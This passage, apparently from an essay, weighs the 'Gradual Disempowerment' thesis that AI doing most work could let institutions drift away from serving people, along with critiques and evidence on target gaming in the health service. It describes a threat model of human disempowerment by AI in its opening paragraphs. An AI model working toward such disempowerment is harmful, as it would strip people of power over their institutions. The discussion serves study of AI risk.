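If the people inside institutions restrain them, replacing those people with software could weaken that restraint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and so would people's power to strike or refuse orders. Institutions could then gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI system seized power and nobody chose that outcome.

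Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that he was sceptical this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their systems to warn them and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think that wouldn't be enough, because competition can push people into choices that harm them collectively. A country that kept humans in jobs AI could do better might fall behind its rivals, even if every AI system in it did what its user intended. The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, but won't leave alone, face a similar problem on a smaller scale.

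The historical half of the argument also needs qualifying. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved but did not serve those people's interests, so dependence protects people only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Evidence from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it generally does not.

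Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the drift they describe needn't involve a goal. For example, a state that neglects its people because it no longer needs them may not have a new aim.

### Cases that people remember

Merton took Balchen's story from a newspaper, and newspapers don't report the applications that officials handle sensibly. Famous failures can show step by step how something goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people pick them knowing how they ended.

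Cheating may have been less common in the health service than the cases above suggest. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of them, or 7%. Another 16 had errors in at least one indicator, which might have been honest mistakes. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7% and 33%, depending on the study, and warn that most of the evidence came to light by chance.

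The German study is less exposed to this problem because it covers both stations that adopted the software and stations that never did. Nobody has done a comparable study of objectives that no member of an organisation holds. A researcher could pick a few hundred organisational targets at random, before knowing which had caused trouble, and ask the staff in confidence whether they believed in them. If nobody defended a target in private, yet the organisation kept finding new ways to meet it after the penalties for missing it had ended, that would be much stronger evidence than another anecdote like the one about trolleys.
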